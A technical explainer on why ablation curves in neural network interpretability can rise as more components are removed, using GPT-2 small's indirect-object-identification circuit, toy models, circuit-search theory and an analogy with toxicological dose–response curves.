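# Non-monotonic ablation curves: how to read a network that suffers less as more of it is removed

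## Ablation, circuits and dose–response curves

Ablation is a method for finding out how a neural network works. Researchers replace the output of one part of the network with a stand-in value, run the network again on the same inputs, and measure how its performance on a task changes. Repeating this with more and more of the network removed gives an ablation curve, which plots performance against the amount removed. Some curves fall and then recover, and others rise before they fall, although one would expect performance only to decline. Curves that change direction like this are called non-monotonic, and it is often unclear what to conclude from them. Toxicologists face a similar problem and have argued for decades over substances whose effects at low doses seem opposite to their effects at high doses.

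### The parts of a language model

Most ablation studies of language models concern transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current ones. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. It is simply the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

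r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a the output of the layer's attention block and m the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention block consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own result to the stream. A head moves information from one token's position to another. The MLP works on each position separately, and its units are neurons. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary; the higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

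A component here is any part of the network that a researcher can remove separately: a head, a layer, a neuron, or an edge (the connection that carries one component's output to a later component's input). Removing one is technically easy because outputs add up in the residual stream. But the effects of removing several don't necessarily add up, because every later layer takes the altered stream as input and computes something different.

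### The running example: indirect object identification

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model continues with "Mary". This task, indirect object identification (IOI), became a standard test case after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use it because they understand its internals unusually well.

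The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one (here, "Mary" minus "John"). Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

A circuit is a subset of components that someone proposes as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The label 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

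| Head group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject (S), "John" |
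| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of "Mary" |

The negative name movers look odd because they work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss from confident mistakes, but they did not test this.

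### Faithfulness and completeness

To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see whether what is left still behaves like the whole model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several values that can replace each ablated output, including zero, the component's average over some reference set, and its value on a different prompt. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names because zeros gave noisy results.

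Faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the whole model's behaviour. For IOI the circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the model's 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. Later work mostly uses a normalised version, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

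Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full network, and 0 means that it does no better than ∅. A circuit can also score above 1, as could happen if it leaves out the negative name movers. Whether that counts as a good result depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the components that help with a task and for finding all those that affect it, including the harmful ones.

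To test completeness, the researcher ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. Arora and colleagues score the remaining network with the faithfulness formula, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Wang and colleagues' original definition is stricter. It requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike whichever part of the circuit one removes from both. The IOI circuit did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but when they searched for bad cases, they found subsets that produced a gap between the two of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

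### Removing more components, or more of one

One way to remove more of a network is to ablate one head, then two, then three. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Their faithfulness curve is an ablation curve when read from the largest circuit to the smallest.

The alternative is to weaken a single component by degrees. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, do so with neurons that carry a model's verdict on whether a statement is true. Each statement x has a partner x′ that differs only in the attribute it asserts, so that one is true and the other false. They set the neuron's activation to

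a(x) + k[a(x′) − a(x)]

so that k = 0 leaves the neuron as it was, k = ½ removes the difference between true and false, and k = 1 gives the neuron the value it would have had on the opposite statement. Their series goes on to k = 4, well past a full swap.

When an ablation curve is made by removing more and more components, its shape depends on the order of removal, because each step removes a different component. A change in the curve's direction may therefore come from the particular component removed at that step. Gradually weakening a single component involves no choice of order.

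### Why a steady decline seems natural

If every component added a fixed, helpful amount to the right answer, removing more components could only hurt performance. Few researchers would defend that assumption as stated, but much practice relies on weaker versions of it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that a circuit with more edges contains a more developed version of the model's algorithm, and so should come closer to the model's behaviour overall.

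Search methods also rely on the assumption. A common way to find a small circuit is to start with the whole network and remove components one by one, keeping each removal that does no harm. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that guarantees about how small the resulting circuit will be depend on monotonicity, by which they mean that enlarging a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A faster method, binary search for the point at which a prediction breaks, depends on it too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that this method is unsound in practice because, in all four architectures checked, some larger removal restored a prediction that a smaller one had broken.

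### What a turn in the curve could mean

One possibility is that the circuit omits components that belong in it or includes some that do not, so that removing some components can upset a balance and removing more can restore it. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example built on exclusive-or, an operation under which two identical signals cancel. One node in their circuit gives the right answer, and two others carry identical copies of an irrelevant signal. Removing one copy makes the output wrong, and removing the other as well makes it right again. Testing the nodes one at a time would suggest that all three are necessary, when one is enough. Real circuits are imperfect enough for such errors to occur. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three ideals: that the circuit performs as the model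 does, that removing it removes the ability, and that it contains no superfluous edges. The IOI circuit met none of them, although the circuits in the study were far better than random ones.

Another possibility is compensation, or self-repair, in which other components change their contributions and offset part of the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which used its own set of prompts, reports a drop of 0.28 from a logit difference of 2.57. Removing the eight backup name movers as well reduced the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of all these heads' separate effects. The circuit may accurately describe the intact model here even though the curve misleads about how much the name movers matter.

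The model may also contain opposing processes, some raising the score of the right answer and some lowering it. Ablating those that lower it improves performance. The negative name movers are a small example. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports a larger one, in which removing a few heads from the language model SmolLM3 raised its accuracy on held-out arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5%. Gains on the three other tasks tested with that model were between one and three percentage points, so such a large gain is probably not typical.

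These explanations can be true at the same time. After the name movers were removed, the negative name movers opposed "Mary" less strongly, and head 10.7 even began to support it, so the same head showed both opposition and compensation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that what looks like compensation is generally opposition that was already present. On their account, a later component opposes an earlier one's signal in fixed proportion, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach behaved this way.

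All of this assumes that the turn in the curve is not a measurement artefact, which should be ruled out first. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that small, reasonable-looking changes in the ablation method often shift faithfulness scores significantly. The choice of prompts can also mislead. Wu and colleagues note that a poor circuit may match the model on one prompt by coincidence, and that adding edges can then spoil the match even as the circuit improves in general. Curves for single prompts are therefore highly non-monotonic, but averaging over many prompts makes them much less so.

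### Dose and response in toxicology

Toxicologists plot a substance's effect against its dose, traditionally using one of two models. In the threshold model, a substance does no harm below a certain dose, and harm increases above it. Regulators have mostly applied this model to substances that do not cause cancer. In the linear no-threshold model, the usual choice for carcinogens, harm rises in proportion to dose from zero, so no dose is entirely safe. In a third pattern, hormesis, low doses benefit or stimulate and high doses harm or inhibit. If the plot measures harm, such as the number of tumours, the hormetic curve looks like a J, dipping below the untreated level before it climbs. If it measures something desirable, such as growth, the curve looks like an upside-down U. Scientists still disagree about how common hormesis is.

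All three shapes have counterparts in ablation. A network with spare capacity may lose no performance until removal passes some point, as in the threshold model. Performance may instead fall in proportion to the amount removed. It may also improve when a little is removed and collapse when a lot is, as in hormesis. Hormesis is only one kind of non-monotonic response. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) defines a *non-monotonic dose-response curve* as any relationship in which the response does not simply increase or decrease with dose. An ablation curve that falls and then recovers fits that definition without being hormetic.

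Ablation experiments and dose–response studies share a basic design. In both, researchers disturb a complex system by graded amounts, record an outcome, and try to infer from the shape of the curve what is going on inside. The problems of choosing doses, fitting curves and telling a real change in the curve's direction from noise carry over fairly directly to ablation.

The analogy between ablation and dose–response experiments is much weaker when it comes to experimental conditions. A dose can have lasting effects on an animal, so toxicologists compare groups of different animals, usually at a handful of doses. Earlier ablations don't affect a network with fixed weights. Ahmad and colleagues treat its computation as deterministic, so the same input and ablation give the same output. A researcher can therefore test thousands of doses on identical inputs, with the intact network as an exact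 control for each. It remains uncertain whether the curve would look the same with other prompts or another stand-in value, and repeating the identical run can't resolve this.

Organisms and networks also compensate differently. An organism may take hours or weeks to adapt to a poison, whereas the later layers of a network respond within the same forward pass, without any change to the weights. Dose is also not always comparable. Weakening one component resembles giving more of one substance, but removing ten different heads in turn is closer to adding ten substances to a mixture, so "a larger dose" has no single meaning until someone fixes the order of removal.

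## Why removing more can hurt less

Nothing in a network's design or training guarantees that each further removal will do more damage. An example with three components is enough to show this and how much the shape of an ablation curve depends on the order of removal.

### A model with three components

Suppose that a network's score for the right answer is

y = 3p + 2b(1 − p) − 1.5s

Each letter equals 1 while its component is in place and 0 once a researcher removes it. The promoter p adds 3 to the score. The backup b adds 2, but only when the promoter has been removed. The suppressor s subtracts 1.5 whether or not the others are present. This invented model is not evidence about real networks, but its arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

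| Order of removal | Intact | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, s, b | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| s, p, b | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| b, p, s | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the promoter is removed first, the score drops by only 1, because the backup makes up two of the three points lost. Removing the suppressor next raises the score to 2, which is higher than the intact network's score. When the suppressor is removed first, the score doubles and then declines to zero. In the last row, removing the backup has no visible effect, but removing the promoter next lowers the score by the full 3 points, to −1.5. This is lower than the score with no components at all, so removing the suppressor last raises it back to zero.

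The three orders missing from the table also produce a change of direction, and the suppressor causes it every time. Without the suppressor, the curve would run 3, 2, 0 or 3, 3, 0, neither of which rises. A backup on its own can make early removals look harmless, but it can't make a removal beneficial unless the backup is stronger than the component it replaces. Compensation therefore explains a flat stretch in a curve more easily than a rise.

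Suppressors can survive training because training reduces the average error over all the data, so a component that helps on most inputs may remain even if it does harm on a few. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports an early example in two classification networks, where ablations generally lowered overall performance but consistently improved it for particular classes. The curve for one of those classes could therefore rise while the curve for the whole test set fell.

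### When faithfulness is not monotonic

Hadad and colleagues define monotonicity for a yes-or-no test of faithfulness. Let Φ(C, G) be true when circuit C counts as faithful to the full network G. The test is monotonic if, for all circuits C ⊆ C′ ⊆ G,

Φ(C, G) implies Φ(C′, G)

A curve can change direction without violating this. If "faithful" meant only that the score stays above zero, removing p, s and b in that order from the invented model would give three passes and then a failure, with no recovery afterward.

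The full version of their exclusive-or example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six nodes. The nodes are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. The output combines all six with ⊕, which cancels everything except x₂. The three nodes described earlier are v₁, v₂ and v₃. Removing v₂ leaves the output as x₂ ⊕ x₁, and removing v₃ as well restores it to x₂.

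Exclusive-or may look like a special case, but plain subtraction has the same effect. In another of their examples, the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At x = 1, deleting the three terms from left to right gives outputs of 1, 0, 1 and 0. None of the terms responds to the loss of another. The first two merely cancel, and removing one of them exposes the other.

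### What this does to circuit searches

Non-monotonicity causes problems for searches for small circuits because most test one removal at a time. Hadad and colleagues distinguish several senses in which a circuit can be minimal and work out what each search can guarantee for a network of n components.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example in the six-node network | Search that reaches it | Tests, roughly |
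|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | All six nodes | Binary search | log n |
| Locally minimal | No single component can go | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Greedy search, repeated until nothing changes | n² at most |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components can go | v₂, v₄ | One greedy pass, if faithfulness is monotonic | n |

Greedy search, the one-by-one removal described earlier, deletes only v₆ from the six-node network, whatever the order, because every other single removal changes the output. It stops with five nodes, although v₁ alone would be enough, and repeating the pass doesn't help. The five-node set is locally minimal, since removing any one node from it changes the output, though Hadad and colleagues present it as merely quasi-minimal. The gap in size between the set greedy search finds and the smallest one that works has no upper limit, because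 a greedy search can keep every cancelling pair added to the ReLU example.

With a monotonic test, this can't happen. Suppose the search kept a component that a smaller faithful circuit within its result lacks. When the search tested that component, the whole smaller circuit was still in place, so by monotonicity the network would have stayed faithful without the component, and the search would have deleted it.

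Binary search is quicker and makes fewer assumptions. It puts the components in a fixed order, removes the first half, and then moves the cut forwards or backwards depending on whether the network still passes. It always ends at a point where one more removal turns a pass into a failure. But if the curve isn't monotonic, there may be several such points, and the result doesn't show which one the search has found.

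This happens often enough in language models to matter. *Through the Looking Glass* ranks the components behind a prediction and looks for the smallest number that must be removed, starting from the top, to change the prediction. The study tested every number in turn. Depending on the model, 11% to 28% of the predictions that changed returned to the original when more components were removed. Binary search found the true minimum for 84% to 100% of the predictions that changed. When it missed, it overestimated the minimum, by as many as 25 components on Llama-3.2-1B. These percentages are rough because each model had only 25 to 37 such predictions. But the search errors did not show up in the medians, so a researcher who looked only at summary figures would have missed them.

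The opposite experiment, keeping a chosen set of components and ablating everything else, also gave non-monotonic results. On Llama-3.2-1B, keeping about 154, 282, 588 and 1,724 components preserved the prediction in 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of cases. The author attributes this to the method rather than the circuits, arguing that ablating nearly everything pushes the network into states far from any it reaches in normal use, and that how far depends on the set kept, in ways unrelated to whether that set is the real mechanism. That seems right, and it is a reason to be more suspicious of reversals near the far end of an ablation curve than of those near the start.

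### Conditions that guarantee monotonicity

Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic under a much stricter test than usual. The circuit has to stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network for every input in a region Z. It also has to do so whichever values the removed components take from inputs in a region Z′. Monotonicity follows if two conditions hold:

- Z′ contains Z.
- The network's activations are closed under concatenation. If some components take their values from one input in Z′ and the rest take theirs from another, then some single input in Z′ must produce that same combination.

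A component put back into the circuit takes its actual value for the current input instead of a substitute. Under these conditions, that value was already among the substitutes allowed in the smaller circuit. Every case for the larger circuit is therefore also a case for the smaller one, so the larger circuit's worst error can't be greater than the smaller one's.

The second condition is hard to satisfy in a layered network. Later components compute their outputs from earlier ones, so an early value from one input and a late value from another usually won't occur together on any input. The test is also slow. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a complete greedy search that certified each step over a range of inputs, with fixed substitutes, took about 50 minutes on average, compared with about a quarter of a second for the same search with the usual checks on samples. The networks in the experiments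 had between 8 and 72 components. The proof doesn't cover ordinary ablation of a language model, which replaces each removed component's output with one value or a few sampled ones.

Another option is to change the measure. For single prompts, where a match may be a coincidence, Wu and colleagues recommend a pessimistic version of their unfaithfulness score that enforces monotonicity. This is sensible for ranking circuits but no use for studying a recovery, because a monotonic score can't show one.

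### Noising, denoising and interaction

The rises described so far come from components that each contribute a fixed amount and cancel each other out. In a transformer, a component's effect also depends on what the other components are doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for that dependence.

*Noising* and *denoising* both use pairs of prompts. The clean prompt a might be the sentence about Mary and John, and the corrupted prompt a′ the same sentence with three unrelated names. In noising, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. This is an ordinary ablation in which the replacement value comes from the corrupted prompt. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's clean output. Noising tests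 whether the component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

Write Y(u, v) for the logit difference when the model runs on prompt u and the component's output comes from prompt v. Then

noising effect = Y(a, a) − Y(a, a′)

denoising effect = Y(a′, a) − Y(a′, a′)

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The promoter's two effects differ widely in the invented model. Removing it from the intact network lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, a noising effect of 1. Restoring it to a network with nothing else in place raises the score from 0 to 3, a denoising effect of 3. The interaction is −2, which is the backup's contribution. In GPT-2 small, the name mover 9.9 shows the same pattern, with a noising effect of 0.29 and a denoising effect of 2.58.

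Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive what controls the size of the interaction. A component's output reaches the later layers through the residual stream, but so does everything that bypasses the component. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_B the change in what bypasses it. If the later computation is smooth enough to differentiate twice, then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

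where H is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the states between the clean and corrupted runs. It measures how curved the later computation is. The size of the interaction can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. It is zero if the component or its bypass doesn't change, and also if the later layers simply add the effects of the two changes together, as a linear computation would.

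Their experiments fit this account. As they moved a head's output gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the two prompts differ in a single word, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On IOI prompts with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509. They also checked 129 transformers compiled from short programs. Researchers use these as test cases because the correct circuit is known. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero throughout, so a method that works on such test cases may never have been tested on a network where the interaction is large.

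An ablation curve can be non-monotonic even when the components don't interact. In a network with y = 3p − 1.5s, for example, removing s always raises the score. When components do interact, removing the same one can also lower the score at one point in the series and raise it at another.

### Splitting up a joint removal

When a researcher ablates two components A and B together, the loss is

loss(A and B) = loss(A) + loss(B) + x(A, B)

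where x is the cross-interaction, the part that the separate losses don't add up to. If x is positive, each component matters more once the other is gone. In the invented model the promoter costs 1 on its own, the backup costs 0 and the two together cost 3, so x is +2. (For a backup the cross-interaction is positive although the interaction above was negative, because one counts losses from removal and the other compares removal with restoration.) If x is negative, each matters less once the other is gone. That happens in a chain, where one component processes only what another delivers: removing either stops the chain, and removing both can do no more.

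GPT-2 small has both positive and negative cross-interactions. In prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer endings above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the second MLP layer lowered its score on this task by 0.374, ablating the third lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107, a cross-interaction of +0.216. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads depend on information from the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. All 36 pairs between these groups had negative cross-interactions, as expected of a chain.

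For larger sets, the loss is the sum of the single losses plus a cross-interaction for every pair, every triple and so on up to the whole set. A set of n components has 2ⁿ − n − 1 of these extra terms, which is 4 for three components and about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Measuring them all is infeasible, and single-head scores, however precise, leave them out, so they can't predict the effect of removing several heads together.

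The same sum shows what happens at each step of an ablation curve. If a researcher has already removed a set R and now removes component c, the additional loss is

loss(c) + the cross-interactions of c with every non-empty subset of R

The curve rises when this total is negative. That can happen because c was harmful from the start, like the suppressor. It can also happen when c was helpful in the intact network but its negative cross-interactions with what has already been removed outweigh its own contribution.

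### Removing 26 heads or all 144

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a case in the IOI circuit where a helpful group of heads becomes harmful. On 1,000 prompt pairs, they replaced the outputs of different groups of heads in GPT-2 small with their values on the corrupted prompt.

| Heads ablated | Mean loss in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads of the circuit | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
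| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Shi and colleagues had seen something similar when removing edges instead of heads.

If the two groups' effects simply added up, removing everything would produce a loss of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual loss was 3.68, so the cross-interaction is −2.52 (the published figure, computed before rounding). With the circuit in place, removing the other 118 heads increases the loss by 1.44, so they support the right name. With the circuit gone, removing them reduces the loss by 1.08 (1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08), so they push towards the wrong name.

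The prompts come from the generator that Wang and colleagues used, for which the intact model's mean logit difference was 3.56. If the value is similar here, removing the circuit would leave a difference of about −1.2, a clear preference for the wrong name, and removing every head would leave about −0.1. A result near zero is unsurprising when every head's output comes from a sentence about other people, because little remains to favour either name. Since the curve ends near zero, any partial removal that drives the score well below zero must be followed by a rise, as with the order b, p, s in the invented model. The stand-in values may therefore cause part of the turn by setting where the curve ends.

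### How far these numbers explain the mechanism

The negative cross-interaction is evidence against the 118 heads being a reserve that takes over when the circuit fails. If they were, they would matter more after the circuit's removal, the cross-interaction would be positive, and ablating them as well would make things worse, but it made things better. Heads inside the circuit could still compensate for one another. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads include the backup name movers, and removing all 26 at once hides any compensation among them.

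Beyond that, we can learn little about the mechanism from these numbers. The −2.52 is a net figure for two large groups, so some of the 118 heads may still help while others do harm. It also doesn't explain why they push towards "John". The name occurs twice in the prompt, so heads that favour repeated words may push towards it unopposed once the circuit is removed, but the experiment did not test this. Even for a single pair of heads, the sign of their interaction doesn't identify the mechanism. The cross-interactions between the S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers are all positive, as they would be for backups, but here the reason is that the negative name movers do less harm when S-inhibition is missing.

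The result also comes from one particular choice of prompts and stand-in values. Once the circuit is removed, the remaining heads receive a mixture of signals from two different sentences, which no real prompt would produce. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, using averages and their own prompts, the loss was 0.46 rather than 1.44. Effects also vary widely across prompt pairs; for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than its mean. The confidence intervals are narrow because there were 1,000 pairs, and they apply only to the means. On 140 of those pairs, removing all the heads hurt performance at least as much as removing the circuit.

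The experiment gives only three points on the ablation curve, at 0, 26 and 144 heads removed. They show that the score falls and later recovers, but the lowest point could be anywhere between 0 and 144, and there could be other turns. Finding them would require removing the heads in smaller steps, in a stated order.

One recent method of scoring circuits can hide the effect altogether. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) divides the loss from removing a circuit by the loss from removing every candidate component. On the figures above, the IOI circuit would score 4.75 / 3.68, or 1.29. The paper caps this score at 1 when summarising it across circuit sizes, so a circuit gets no extra credit if removing it does more damage than removing everything. The cap is reasonable for comparing search methods, but anyone looking for a turn in the curve needs the uncapped values.

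## Choosing what to remove, in what order and what replaces it

To produce an ablation curve, a researcher has to decide which parts of the network to remove, in what order, what to replace them with and how to score the result. Any of these choices can change the curve's shape, even if the network stays the same.

### What replaces a component

Researchers can choose among at least five kinds of stand-in value.

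| Method | What replaces the component's output | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Zero may be far from any value the component normally takes |
| Mean | Its average over a reference set of prompts | The average may match no actual prompt |
| Resample | Its value on a prompt drawn at random | Brings in details of that other prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a partner prompt that differs only in what the task depends on | Leaves untouched whatever the two prompts share |
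| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Needs fitting, and the best constant depends on what else is missing |

Li and Janson (2024) separate two kinds of damage in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A replacement deletes information about the prompt that later layers would have used, and this loss is what the researcher wants to measure. It may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model then processes the prompt as if it were a different one, or receives contradictory signals that never occurred together in training.

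Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a constant can. It uses the value a that minimises

E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction for prompt x, M(x; a) its prediction with the component fixed at a, L the distance between the two, and E the average over prompts. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from such a method must be spoofing. For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small, the loss on IOI under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most components matter little for IOI, so a typical one has little genuine loss to find. Even so, a curve made with zeros may mostly record the harm that the zeros do. Counterfactual values came much closer, with a median ratio of 88.9%.

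The methods also remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. The suppressor in the invented three-component model subtracts 1.5 on every prompt. Zeroing it raises the score by 1.5, but replacing it with its mean changes nothing because its output always equals its mean. If the score rises under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, the rise may therefore come from removing a constant contribution.

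The choice of replacement can change which components belong in a circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One edge carries each character's position to an attention head. Zeroing that edge breaks the model, but resampling its value from another text has no effect, because positions are the same in every text. Whether the edge is part of the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

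In many recent models, it matters less whether removed units are set to zero or to their mean activation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops from the two methods and found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, where average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero. Much of what researchers know about circuits, including the IOI circuit, comes from GPT-2, so those results may be unusually sensitive to the method. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads important for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on a set of word problems fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference well within the variation between samples.

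Agreement between zeros and means doesn't extend to every method. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that several gradient-based rankings do well with counterfactual values but much worse with zeros.

### States the network never reaches

Even if each component is given a value it takes on some real input, the combination can be one the network never normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two neurons' joint activations always lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. One prompt puts them at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Taking the first neuron's value from the first prompt and the second neuron's from the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin, about 41% farther than the circle's edge. The same can happen with almost any shape except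 a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

Such a state may be harmless if later layers respond as they would have otherwise. It is harmful when it activates pathways that are inactive in normal use, because the researcher may then credit the removed component with an effect that the intervention created.

With counterfactual values, this problem should be worst partway through a series. The network reaches both ends of the series in normal use, one on the original prompt and the other on its partner, but in between it gets a mixture of the two. A curve could dip in the middle and recover at the end just because the contradictions appear and then disappear, which may partly explain why replacing all 144 heads did less harm than replacing 26. A series that uses zeros doesn't end in a state the network reaches in normal use.

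Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, defend mean ablation by arguing that unfamiliar states should harm performance much more often than they help. They conclude that a circuit that still works with everything else at its mean is unlikely to look better than it is. This is reasonable for testing whether a circuit is sufficient, but less useful for interpreting an ablation curve, where artificial harm at one step can produce an artificial recovery at the next.

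They also object, with good reason, that paired prompts can miss part of a circuit. In one of their tasks, a model trained on Python code has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them doesn't disturb the part of the circuit that copies the name.

Researchers can check for unfamiliar states directly. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to each component's activations in unmodified runs, and then computes how far a replacement a lies from it:

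D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

By default it flags any value above 2. That is sensible for one neuron, where it means two standard deviations. But for a 64-dimensional head output, ordinary activations would have a D of about 8 (the square root of 64), so the default would flag nearly everything. A cut-off taken from unmodified runs, such as their 99th percentile, avoids this. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides test cases with known answers for judging such detectors.

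### The dose that each prompt gets

Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale. It requires pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If a neuron's activation is a(x) on one prompt and a(x′) on its partner, the midpoint is m = [a(x) + a(x′)]/2 and the contrast is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

At a dose of +1, the neuron has its normal value. At 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has its partner's value, which gives the opposite signal. A dose below −1 exaggerates the opposite signal, and one above +1 exaggerates the original.

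The table shows three invented pairs, whose six activations average 2.

| Pair | a(x) | a(x′) | m | Δ | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 | −4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.4 | −5 | +5 |

For pair A, zero ablation gives 2(4 − 0)/(−2) = −4, which means the signal is reversed and four times as strong. Mean ablation is no more reliable. On pair C, it makes the original signal five times as strong, so if the neuron supports the right answer, "removing" it should raise the score. A researcher who saw only that rise might conclude that the neuron suppresses the right answer.

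Replacing x with x′ reverses the sign of every dose, so the doses average zero over the two prompts of a pair, but almost no single prompt gets a dose of zero. After the ablation, the neuron has the same value on both prompts, so it no longer distinguishes them, but that value still favours one of the two answers. In Li and Janson's terms, the ablation removes the information but leaves some spoofing.

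Real neurons show the same spread. Ahmad and colleagues found mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in either direction on single pairs, among neurons that carry true-or-false verdicts. The extremes come from pairs with little contrast, where the formula divides by a small Δ. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements is about equally likely to give a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, or near −1, which is a complete reversal, depending on whether the sampled statement has the same truth value as the original.

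A researcher who wants a particular dose can solve the formula for the replacement:

v = m − λΔ/2

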